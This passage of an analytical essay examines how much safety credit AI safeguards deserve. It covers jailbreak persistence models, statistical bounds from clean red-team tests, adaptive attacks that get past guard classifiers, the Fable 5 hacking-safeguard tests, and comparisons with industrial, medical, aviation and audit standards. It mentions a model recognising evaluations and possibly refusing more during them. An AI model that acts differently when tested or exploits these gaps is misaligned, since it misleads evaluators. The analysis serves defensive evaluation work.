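The calculation holds only while the safeguards take as much effort to evade as they did in the test. After release, far more people look for weaknesses, and one of them may publish a *universal jailbreak*, a simple method that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards. The developer in the example therefore keeps red-teaming after release. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the risk is forecast to rise above *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

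Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, but they show how a developer could check whether it is short enough. They simulated many deployments in which all the safeguards suddenly failed. Risk didn't jump at once, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. In the example run, risk took three months to exceed *T*. If the repair takes one month, the developer has two months to notice the problem.

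That margin comes from example settings. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts, which looks doubtful because news that a model will now answer anything could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The margin also disappears for quicker kinds of harm. Clymer and colleagues warn that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can do serious damage, and they leave those cases to future work.

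### The weakest links

Some of the most important numbers can't come from testing. In the worked example, suppose that 10% of attackers, instead of 5%, would persist for 150 days, and 75% would give up after 30. The assistant's contribution rises from 3.75 to 5.25 deaths, above the threshold, although the safeguards and the red-team results are unchanged. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers persist. The safety case relies on expert assessment for this part, and Clymer and colleagues describe the whole thing as a toy model with very uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but add that too much caution would lead to false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

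The comparison between red-teamers and novices is also less reassuring than it looks, because the public is much larger than the red team, even if each red-teamer is more skilled than each attacker. Suppose that skilled people need 50,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Twenty red-teamers working 200 hours each would have about an 8% chance of finding it before release. If curious users together spend the equivalent of 100,000 skilled hours, they have an 86% chance. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, later attackers spend almost no time on evasion. The continuous red-teaming in the safety case is meant to deal with this, so the claim depends much more on that red-teaming than on the test before release.

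Another sub-claim is that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. The 2025 safety case supports this partly by saying that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That evidence is weaker now that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has reported significant rates of the model recognising that it is in an evaluation, sometimes without saying so. A model can recognise a test without faking good behaviour, but if it refuses more often when it suspects one, the red team will overestimate how long evasion takes.

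The argument is also limited to novices. A safety case for a model like Mythos 5, which might help well-resourced teams too, would need a second argument with a different red team, larger budgets and an actual estimate of the chance of theft.

### What one success proves

Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that one successful attack in a safeguard test shows that some harm remains possible, but a better safeguard score doesn't show that little harm remains possible.

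One reason is that a filter can score better by blocking prompts that would have failed anyway, like most of those blocked in the test by Luo and colleagues. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often an attacker who wrote natural-sounding prompts got harmful answers. Without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. A guard model reduced this to 3%, but five of the six other safeguards left the rate within the margin of error of 74%.

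Safeguards that block every attack in testing can still leave very different amounts of risk. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a safeguard that lets an AI agent act only if the stored information behind the action comes from a trusted source. No attack succeeded while the records of those sources were intact, but 8.8% succeeded when attackers had forged a tenth of the confirmations. Another safeguard that also blocked every attack might not depend on these records at all. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes a similar point about models, which choose each word partly at random in normal use. In one example, the most likely answer was harmless, but the other likely continuations had a combined 28% chance of leading to harm. A tester who checked only the most likely answer would have recorded a pass.

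There may also be a limit to what better classifiers can achieve. A guard often has to judge a request by its context, such as a user's statement that they work on vaccines, and an attacker can copy that statement. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* derives a minimum amount of help that attackers can get in the worst case from any such system that still gives useful answers. It proposes adding information that is hard to copy, such as a trusted credential. If this is right, a guard could get better at recognising requests that sound malicious without lowering the risk from people who know how to sound innocent.

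### What a clean test proves

A test without any failures does put a limit on the failure rate, as long as the requests in it are independent random samples of the requests the evaluator cares about. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

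Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses all of them could still have a failure rate of about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would refuse all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

Before using the bound, the evaluator has to check that no attacks actually succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared ways of scoring 1,040 answers to attacks, 48 of which were labelled successful. One automatic method flagged three answers, none of them among the 48, because it looks for toxic language and most of the harmful instructions were polite. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grading model refused to grade 240 answers, and a second model judged 167 of them harmful. Counting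 every refusal to grade as a failed attack would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

The trials may not be independent either. Tests often include several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that treats *n* prompts in groups of *m* as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent trials, where *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent trials, and the limit rises to very roughly 1 in 90.

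An evaluation also has to make clear what counts as one trial. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, stated that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. The four prompts give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't include the number of harmful ones among the 1,640.

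### Kaur's claims ladder

Kaur also calculates how large a clean test must be to support various claims. Each column of the table compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is the one at the top with the hypothesis that it is half that. "Odds" means the odds of the higher rate against the lower one.

| Claim after a test with no failures | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
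| The harm rate has some upper bound | Any size | Any size | Any size | Any size |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

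The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. This is enough for every claim in the first column, but only for the first two in the second column and the upper bound in the others. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit, which rules out every claim except the upper bound for harms as rare as 1 in 100,000. For such harms, the developer needs evidence other than a bigger benchmark.

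A developer can choose a row by comparing how bad the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and both hypotheses seemed equally likely before the test, the test has to lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100 to justify release.

Kaur describes a tenfold shift at the 1% level as stronger than anything current system cards claim. But the shift is away from a rate of 1% and towards a rate of 0.5%, which would still mean 5,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests. That could be a useful result if the harmful answers were insults, but it would be little comfort if they helped someone with a pathogen.

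The same mathematics limits the asymmetry argument. One failure in 520 trials favours a failure rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by a factor of about seven, because the higher rate would normally produce about five failures. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate, but only by a factor of 1.5. A single failure therefore shows that an attack is possible, but it can be weak evidence about how common failures are, and may even support a lower estimate of the failure rate.

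### Why these bounds don't cover adaptive attackers

The limit of 1 in 174 applies to requests like those in the test, but attackers choose their own. Even an attacker with no special skill can keep trying. If the true chance of success were 1 in 174 per attempt and the attempts were independent, 500 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker can do far better by learning from each failure.

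Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless we assume some connection between the test requests and those made in use. The system could fail on every request of a type that is almost absent from the test but common among attackers. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Because this comparison covers only ordinary use, the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

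*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3-8B recognised all the harmful prompts from a standard automated attack, but only one of 50 when the attack took the guard into account as well as the model. Against this second attack, WildGuard, another guard, recognised 11 and the paper's own method 24. The result on the standard attack would have supported a very low bound on how often Llama Guard misses harmful prompts, but that bound would not have held against the second attack.

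Testers can act as adaptive attackers, but then the number of prompts is no longer the number of trials. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need another person, or at least a fresh start. If ten independent experts all fail, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% for the chance that another expert like them would succeed. Getting the bound below 1% would take about 300 experts, all of whom fail.

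A good expert's failed attack can be much stronger evidence than a failed prompt. If an expert would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, a failure reduces the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts to achieve the same reduction at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the expert would break even strong systems 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the experts succeed against systems of known quality. Kaur recommends testing them on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that hardly any laboratory reports the result. For external safeguards, a developer could build a copy of the system with a deliberate weakness and see how many red-teamers find it.

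### The tests of Fable 5's hacking safeguards

Section 3.3 of the Fable 5 system card covers four groups of testers who tried to break the model's safeguards against hacking: the UK AI Security Institute, participants in an outside bug bounty (a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses), Anthropic's own red team and other external testers. Some of the testing used Opus 4.8, and those results apply to Fable 5 only if the classifiers work equally well on both models' answers. Anthropic concludes in the executive summary that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

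The words in brackets are well supported, since the institute's testers did get answers to single questions. "Extremely difficult" is a claim about effort, and whether it holds depends on what counts as breaking the safeguards. The testers needed a few hours to get a single answer, which is not extreme. The claim is more plausible for a complete attack, because they could not reliably carry one out.

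The strength of that failure as evidence depends on how long the testers had. If successes came at a constant rate, the rule of three would apply to hours as well as prompts, so after *H* hours without a success, the rate could still be as high as 3/*H* per hour. After 100 hours, that would be one success every 33 hours, and after 1,000 hours, one every 333. Even after the 1,000-hour test, outsiders who put in 10,000 equally skilled hours could have about 30 successes. The institute's finding is also weaker evidence than a test with no successes, because testers who can't complete an attack reliably may still complete one occasionally.

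Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded against Fable 5 in 5% of tasks. This is far below its rate against Opus 4.8, but one success in every 20 tasks is not rare. The four groups had different goals and methods, so their attempts can't be combined into one large sample.

Anthropic's conclusion reasonably summarizes how hard the testers found their work. To turn it into a claim about risk using Clymer and colleagues' method, the company would need a curve of hours against tasks completed, and estimates of how many attackers there are, how long they persist and how much damage they could do. It would also have to treat single answers separately from long attacks, because an attacker may need only one answer from the stronger model and can do the rest with other tools. The example safety case handles this kind of threat worst.

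### Credit for quick repair

Even if every safeguard has weaknesses, some may still deserve credit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which concerns theoretical limits on such safeguards, argues that proving a guard must make errors doesn't determine how likely or how costly a successful attack is, so measuring those still matters. Likewise, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls leading AI systems "persistently vulnerable" to jailbreaks but considers developers' efforts to safeguard them useful.

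Clymer and colleagues give the best reason for crediting an imperfect safeguard. A developer that finds and repairs weaknesses quickly can keep the risk low even if new ones keep appearing. Suppose six universal jailbreaks appear each year, one at a time, and an attacker needs 60 days of unrestricted help. If each jailbreak works for 30 days, the attacker needs two and can finish within months. If each works for two days, the attacker needs 30, which takes about five years. The safeguards fail equally often in both cases, but in the second the attacker will probably give up before finishing.

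This argument deserves credit when the harm takes a long time to carry out. It gives little assurance against harm that needs only one answer from the system, because a single two-day gap is enough. It also depends on the jailbreaks the developer hasn't found. If the developer repairs five of the six jailbreaks in two days each, its recorded average will be two days. If the sixth stays secret and works for 180 days, the true average is about 32 days, and the system is open for more than half the year. People with harmful plans have the most reason to keep a jailbreak secret, though they may have to use it often enough for monitoring to detect it.

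An evaluator can test some of this directly. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response to a new weakness before release. An outside tester could go further by informing the company's management but not its monitoring staff, using a working jailbreak from an ordinary-looking account, and recording how long detection and repair take. The developer must also be willing to restrict access if it can't repair the weakness in time. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in 2026 is at least evidence that a company can withdraw a major product and restore it with stronger safeguards.

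## How engineering, certification and audit credit outside components

Chemical companies have been giving numerical credit to imperfect safeguards since the early 1990s. Their usual method is *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). For each accident scenario, analysts estimate how often its cause occurs, then multiply this frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. If the accident would still happen more often than the company tolerates, the plant needs more protection. This is the product rule again, and it underestimates the accident's frequency if the safeguards can fail together. Most LOPA rules therefore concern which safeguards analysts may count.

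### What counts as a protection layer

The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003), the third part of the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, lists four characteristics of an independent protection layer:

- *Specificity*: its only purpose is to prevent or limit one hazardous event, such as a fire or a toxic release.
- *Independence*: it doesn't depend on the other layers that protect against the same event.
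- *Dependability*: it does what its designers intended, and they have dealt with both random failures, such as a worn part, and systematic ones, such as a software bug that reappears whenever the same conditions recur.
- *Auditability*: engineers can test it regularly.

There are now seven criteria, including protection against tampering and control of later changes, according to Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose president, Ed Marszal, sits on a committee that develops the standard.

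*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British guide from 2009, applies such tests to petrol tanks that might overflow. A complete layer has to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm therefore earns no credit by itself, because the layer also needs the sensor, the alarm display, the operator who responds, and the valve or pump that stops the flow. The layer must not rely on the part whose failure caused the problem, so an alarm that depends on a gauge is worthless if the problem began when that gauge stuck. If the operator caused the problem by forgetting to stop filling the tank, analysts may not be able to count on the same operator to respond to the alarm.

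The credit also depends on the harm being assessed. A bund, the wall around a tank, can keep spilled petrol out of the groundwater, but it doesn't prevent a cloud of petrol vapour from exploding. Primatech points out that the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another.

The guide gives no credit for having one person check another's work unless there is a good reason to expect the second person to notice an error that the first one missed. The check can even do harm, because the first person may take less care knowing that somebody will check. AI developers could make a similar mistake by putting less work into trained refusals because they expect a classifier to catch what the refusals miss.

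The guide followed a 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. A tank's gauge had stuck, and the independent switch that should have stopped the filling didn't work because the padlock that held its test lever in position was missing. A reviewer who looked only at the design would have credited the switch as a separate layer of protection.

### The tenfold cap

An ordinary control system keeps a plant's levels and temperatures normal and can also act as a protection layer. *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2003), the first part of the same standard, limits the credit for this protection to less than a factor of ten unless engineers design the control system to the standard's full requirements. The 2016 edition allows a factor of ten, so an ordinary system that failed only once in 1,000 demands would still count as failing once in ten.

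The British guide sets a similar limit on how rarely analysts may assume the control system will cause an accident. They may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if the plant's own records look better. According to the guide, this is because people may modify an ordinary control system without the strict review that a safety system gets. A good record from before a change is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform afterward.

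The standard defines *safety integrity levels*, which run from a 10- to 100-fold reduction in risk at level 1 to a reduction of more than 10,000-fold at level 4. To claim a higher level, companies must meet stricter requirements for design, testing and management.

The 2016 edition also limits how many times the same control system can appear in one scenario. Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid in tubes, which may burst if the flow drops. The control system could cause the drop, raise an alarm when the tubes get hot, and turn down the flame. Analysts can't count all three as separate. They may credit the control system with one protective function if it caused the drop, or two if a pump failure did.

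Even then, the two functions need separate sensors and separate outputs, and should share only the central processor. Suppose the separate parts of each function fail 5% of the time and the shared processor fails 0.5% of the time. Two functions then fail together about 0.75% of the time, a reduction of more than a hundredfold. Adding a third function would lower this only to 0.51%, far short of a thousandfold reduction. Marszal reports the same pattern from more detailed analyses.

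A second controller that takes over when the first one fails doesn't count as an independent layer, because the two share parts and the second takes over only if the system detects the failure. A spare server running the same guard classifier isn't independent either, since it protects against a crash but misses the same harmful requests as the first.

Some engineers consider the rules on shared parts too strict. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* points out that ignoring a partly dependent layer is pessimistic, while treating it as independent may be too optimistic. The alternative is to model the shared parts explicitly, as in the furnace calculation, but this requires their failure rates.

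### One accident, with and without an ineligible layer

In an example from the British Standards Institution's text, too much pressure in a chemical reactor could burst a column and release flammable vapour. The pressure could rise if the cooling water fails or if the loop that controls the steam heating fails. Analysts estimate that each failure happens once in ten years.

| Factor | Cooling water fails | Steam control fails | Steam control fails, but analysts still credit it |
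|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Control of ignition sources | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steam control loop | 0.1 | No credit | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Restricted access | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

When the cooling water fails, the control loop can still shut off the steam, so the analysts credit it with reducing the accident rate by a factor of ten. They give it no credit when the loop itself has failed, because it can't shut off the steam. The two causes together give 1.1 accidents per million years. Crediting the loop in both cases would have given 0.2, which is 5.5 times too low. A company that tolerated one such accident per million years would then have approved the plant by mistake.

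The credit for the alarm in the second case may also be too generous. The only alarm described in detail signals low cooling water, and it would not sound if the water flowed normally while the steam control failed. The reactor also has a pressure alarm, which might qualify for the credit. If it didn't, this cause alone would lead to one accident per 100,000 years.

The relief valve's figure of 0.01 must come mostly from engineering knowledge and experience with similar valves, because the plant's own tests are too few to establish it. The plant tests the valve once a year and has found no blockage in 15 years. By the formula for tests without a failure, 15 clean results still allow a failure rate of up to 18%. A newly trained guard classifier has no comparable history, and nobody can assume that it fails at the same rate as other guards.

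### How companies applied the rules

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel storage companies had submitted to the British safety regulator. Many failed to show that their layers of protection were independent, often because two layers seemed to share a level gauge or a controller. One counted the gauge both as a cause of overfilling and as a protection against it. Only one of the 15 tested how much its conclusion would change if an assumption was wrong.

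Several also claimed more than the cap allows. One analysis put the failure rate of a high-level alarm at 0.63%, a 158-fold reduction, even though none of the companies claimed that their overfill protection met the standard. The joint failure rate for the alarm and another layer was calculated as 0.12%. With the cap, it would have been 1.9%, about 16 times as high.

The companies often copied failure rates from the standard's example tables without justifying them for their own site. A claim can stay within the cap of ten and still be too high for a particular alarm. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) similarly says that a company needs suitable management systems to support its use of published values.

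Despite these errors, most of the analyses recommended better protection. The review also suggests that a cap is useful because a reader can spot a claimed factor of 158 immediately, but needs to know the plant well to discover that two alarms depend on one gauge.

### Medical software

Manufacturers who follow IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, assume that their software will fail and classify it by the harm that could result, rather than estimate how often it fails. Software is in class C if a failure could lead to death or serious injury, in class B if it could lead to a lesser injury, and in class A if it creates no unacceptable risk. Class C needs the most documentation and checking.

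Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, controls outside the software can lower its safety class. Infusion pump software that could deliver a fatal overdose is in class C. If the manufacturer adds a mechanical limiter that the software can't override, and the worst remaining overdose could cause only a minor injury, the software may move to class B. Under the original 2006 edition, only hardware controls could lower the class. Since a 2015 amendment, an independent software system or a medical procedure, such as a nurse checking the dose, can also do so.

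Under the 2006 edition, software that carries out a risk control gets the class of the hazard it controls. If a second program replaced the mechanical limiter, that program would be class C. Lowering the main program's class therefore moves the demanding work to the safeguard. By the same reasoning, a company that relies on a guard classifier to make a dangerous model safe should test the classifier as thoroughly as the danger requires, even if the classifier began as a simple content filter.

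### Tools and monitors in aviation

Aircraft software developers use software tools to write code, run tests and look for errors. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, they have to qualify such a tool only if it replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output. DO-330 describes how to qualify tools at five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be. Failures of level A software could be catastrophic, while failures of level D software have minor effects.

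| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The judge in an AI evaluation resembles a tool that could miss an error. Its mistakes hardly matter if people also read all the answers, but a missed error does more damage if the developer relies on the judge's verdicts to justify stopping human review or canceling a red-team test. In that case, the judge needs stronger evidence that it is accurate. An evaluator should therefore ask how accurate the judge is and which other checks the developer dropped because of it.

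Aviation also has a method for functions that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network that steers a drone. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for *runtime assurance*, adds a simple monitor to the complex function. If the drone gets too close to a limit, a switch hands control to a simple recovery function, such as one that brakes. The monitor, switch and recovery function need strong evidence that they work, but the neural network needs much less because the other parts prevent its mistakes from causing an accident.

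Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and takes half a second to react. It travels 10 metres before braking and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. If the monitor intervenes at least 60 metres from a forbidden area, the drone stops in time whatever the network does. This calculation depends on the position sensor, the brakes and the wind, but not on how the network chooses its route.

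A sandbox or a limit on payments fits this method well, because a simple program can check whether a model is opening a forbidden file or spending too much. A guard classifier fits badly, because it is a complex learned function monitoring another one, and no measurement corresponds to the 60 metres. The recovery function is also less certain. A stopped drone is usually safe, but a fallback model can continue a harmful task that the first model has half finished.

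### Composed products in security certification

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has rules for combining two components that evaluators have already examined separately. The *dependent component* relies on services from the *base component*. For example, a database might rely on an operating system to check passwords.

The developer first lists what the dependent component needs from the base. The evaluators compare this list with what the base's evaluation covered. If that evaluation left out the password check, the base's certificate provides no evidence about it, and the evaluators need more information. They then test the two components together and look for weaknesses that the combination creates.

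This last step matters for AI systems too. In one case, Anthropic's output classifier flagged text, but a programming error in the connection between the model and the classifier let it through. The model and the classifier could each have passed their own evaluations, but a test of the composed product would cover the connection.

Common Criteria also limits how much assurance an evaluation can provide when it reuses an earlier report on a base component. The highest assurance package for these composed products covers attackers of "enhanced-basic" ability, two levels below the "high" ability covered by the strictest ordinary evaluations. This limit is sensible because evaluators who reuse a report usually know less about the inside of the base component.

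### A supplier's controls in an audit

Companies that provide online services often give their customers a SOC 2 report, which is an independent accountant's report on the company's controls over security and related matters. A supplier may run some of those controls. For example, if a company rents its servers, the supplier decides who can enter the building that houses them.

An audit report can handle a supplier's controls in two ways. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor also examines the supplier's relevant controls, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the *carve-out method*, the auditor leaves them out, and the report lists the controls the company assumes its supplier operates. The auditor still examines how the company monitors the supplier.

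A carve-out makes clear that the company's report does not cover the supplier's controls. A customer who wants to rely on those controls has to get the supplier's own report and check that it covers them for the same period. If the company's report runs through December and the supplier's only through September, neither report covers the supplier's controls from October through December.

AI evaluators could report their results in the same way. In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, a carve-out report would give the model's 5% harm rate as the result and list the classifier as an untested assumption. An inclusive report could give 0.5% only if the evaluator had tested the classifier on the model's answers.

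SOC 2 reports also list controls that customers must operate themselves. A company building on Fable 5 would need such a list, because its programmers have to set up the fallback model. But an audit can establish that a control exists and worked as described without measuring how much harm it prevents, so an evaluator still needs the control's miss rate to give it safety credit.

### Conditions that the fields share

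Five conditions recur in these rules, although not every field requires all of them. SOC 2, for instance, doesn't require a company to calculate whether two controls could fail together.

| Condition | Example | Evidence for a guard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Defined function | A bund protects ground water but doesn't prevent an explosion | The dangers, languages and routes it covers |
| Independence | An alarm can't rely on the gauge that caused the overflow | Its miss rate on harmful answers that the model actually gives |
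| Evidence matched to the credit | A control system must meet the full standard to earn more than a factor of ten | Larger and harder tests for a larger claimed reduction |
| Stated assumptions | A carve-out lists the controls that a supplier should operate | Its version, threshold and exemptions, and what customers must set up |
| Maintenance | Engineers remove and test a relief valve every year | Regular checks that it is running, and a new measurement after each change |

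Under the first condition, no single credit figure can apply to every use of a guard. Llama Guard's miss rate, for example, varied widely with the version and the test data.

### Where guard classifiers differ

Failure rates work best for parts that wear out or break at random. A relief valve that sticks 1% of the time is about equally likely to stick during any emergency. But a guard classifier with a fixed threshold will probably miss the same prompts every time, so someone who finds one can keep using it.

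Safety engineers call these failures systematic, and their standards offer no good formula for them. *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* acknowledges that, with current knowledge, engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. The usual remedy is a careful development process, with reviews, traceable requirements and controlled changes. This would help with a wrongly set threshold or a forgotten exemption, but less with a neural network's own errors, because no reviewer can find the prompts it will miss by reading its weights.

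Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into LOPA, which requires that the event creating the danger not also disable the protection. A harmful request worded to get past the guard does both. Under the strictest version of the rule, the guard would therefore get no credit. That would be unreasonable, since by the same logic a lock would get no credit against burglars.

Common Criteria rates attacks by the effort they take. Evaluators add up points for the time needed, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge, access to the product and special equipment. Attacks scoring up to 9 need only basic ability, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate and 20 to 24 high.

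By this scale, getting a single answer past Fable 5's hacking safeguards would probably score about 6. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed only a few hours, which scores 0 for time, and their expertise scores 6, assuming they had no inside information and used ordinary equipment. The safeguards would therefore fail to protect single answers against even a basic attacker. If a complete attack took an expert three months under the same conditions, it would score 16, and the safeguards would resist attackers of enhanced-basic ability. The score would drop to almost zero once somebody published a working method, so it should be reported with the date of the assessment.

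Guard classifiers are easier to maintain than valves in one respect. Engineers have to remove a relief valve to test it, but a company can send known harmful prompts through its filter every day. If a hidden fault appears *λ* times a year on average and the company tests every *τ* years, the safeguard is out of action for about

*λτ* / 2

of the time, provided this figure is small and the company repairs the fault at once. With one hidden fault every ten years, yearly tests leave the filter out of action 5% of the time, and daily tests about 0.014%. Such tests can find outages, missing connections and wrong settings. They can't find a new jailbreak, so passing them every day for a year says very little about resistance to attack.

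### Functional-safety guidance for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, applies functional safety, the discipline behind IEC 61511, to systems that contain AI. It distinguishes between AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop one, and AI outside the safety function. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods to cover what those standards can't, and no known set of methods is enough for class III.

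A guard classifier that blocks answers automatically makes decisions within a safety function, which is the most demanding use. A small classifier with a few understandable inputs might be in class I. A large language model used as a guard would be in class II at best, and developers would have to show which additional methods make it acceptable. Those who can't could instead put the guard inside a simpler protective system, such as strict access rules, and claim credit mainly for that system.

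The report contains guidance but no requirements, so a company can't certify a product against it. A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements and examples. Older standards are more cautious about AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard that IEC 61511 builds on, recommends against using AI to correct faults in systems at safety integrity level 2 or above.

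These documents mostly concern machines, vehicles and industrial plants, where the main worry is a malfunction. They provide a useful way to classify a guard but no tested method for quantifying how well it stops attackers. A tenfold cap on credit, borrowed from IEC 61511, would still have let an evaluator claim far more protection than OpenAI's moderation filter provided in the experiment by Xin and colleagues, even before the attacker adapted to the filter.

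## What AI developers, testing bodies and laws require

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a policy for deciding when a dangerous model is safe enough to release. Both policies allow that decision to depend on safeguards outside the model, and neither caps the credit a safeguard can receive. Each company wrote its own policy and makes the final decisions under it. Outside testers and legislators have begun to add their own requirements.

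### OpenAI's separate reports on ability and safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, OpenAI reports separately on the model and on its safeguards. For the *Capabilities Report*, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because someone may later find a better way to use it.

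One threshold, called High, applies to a model that could help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not release such a model until it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The evidence goes into a *Safeguards Report*, which lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each one with safeguards, states how well they work and assesses the residual risk. OpenAI also has to choose a measurement and a pass mark for each safeguard. Against malicious users, it can make three kinds of claim:

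| Claim | Typical safeguards | Evidence that the framework suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't get dangerous help | Trained refusals, removal of dangerous knowledge | Red-team successes for a given amount of resources, results of jailbreak bounties |
| OpenAI will catch misuse before it does too much harm | Classifiers, human review, account bans | Precision and recall of each monitor, time taken to fix a new jailbreak |
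| The people with access won't misuse it | Identity checks, vetting, usage limits | A gradual release with careful monitoring for abuse |

This replaced the "post-mitigation score" that OpenAI had used for o1. The framework calls rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". It doesn't explain why, but a filter can bring the score close to zero by blocking openly dangerous questions, even if a red-teamer could get them past the filter by rewording them.

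There is little evidence for the third claim, although OpenAI now relies on it for some of its most dangerous products. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 the company released a hacking model to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Safety then depends on the vetting and on account security, as it does for customers exempted from classifiers. A gradual release can reveal abuse only after the abuse has begun.

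The framework also doesn't define how much risk "sufficiently minimize" allows. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance and so don't commit OpenAI to much. A developer could claim to have minimised the risk sufficiently whether its safeguards fail against 1% of attacks or 20%.

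Testing each filter separately can also miss weaknesses that the filters share. Every filter in the earlier example's two pairs would pass a 6% limit, although one pair together missed 2.5% of harmful requests and the other missed only 0.01%. The framework does not require a joint test, which would show this difference.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts test the safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available.

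OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk. The reasoning is that blocking a request achieves less if the user can get the same help elsewhere. But if several companies followed this rule, each could weaken its safeguards in response to the others.

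### New rules for Critical models

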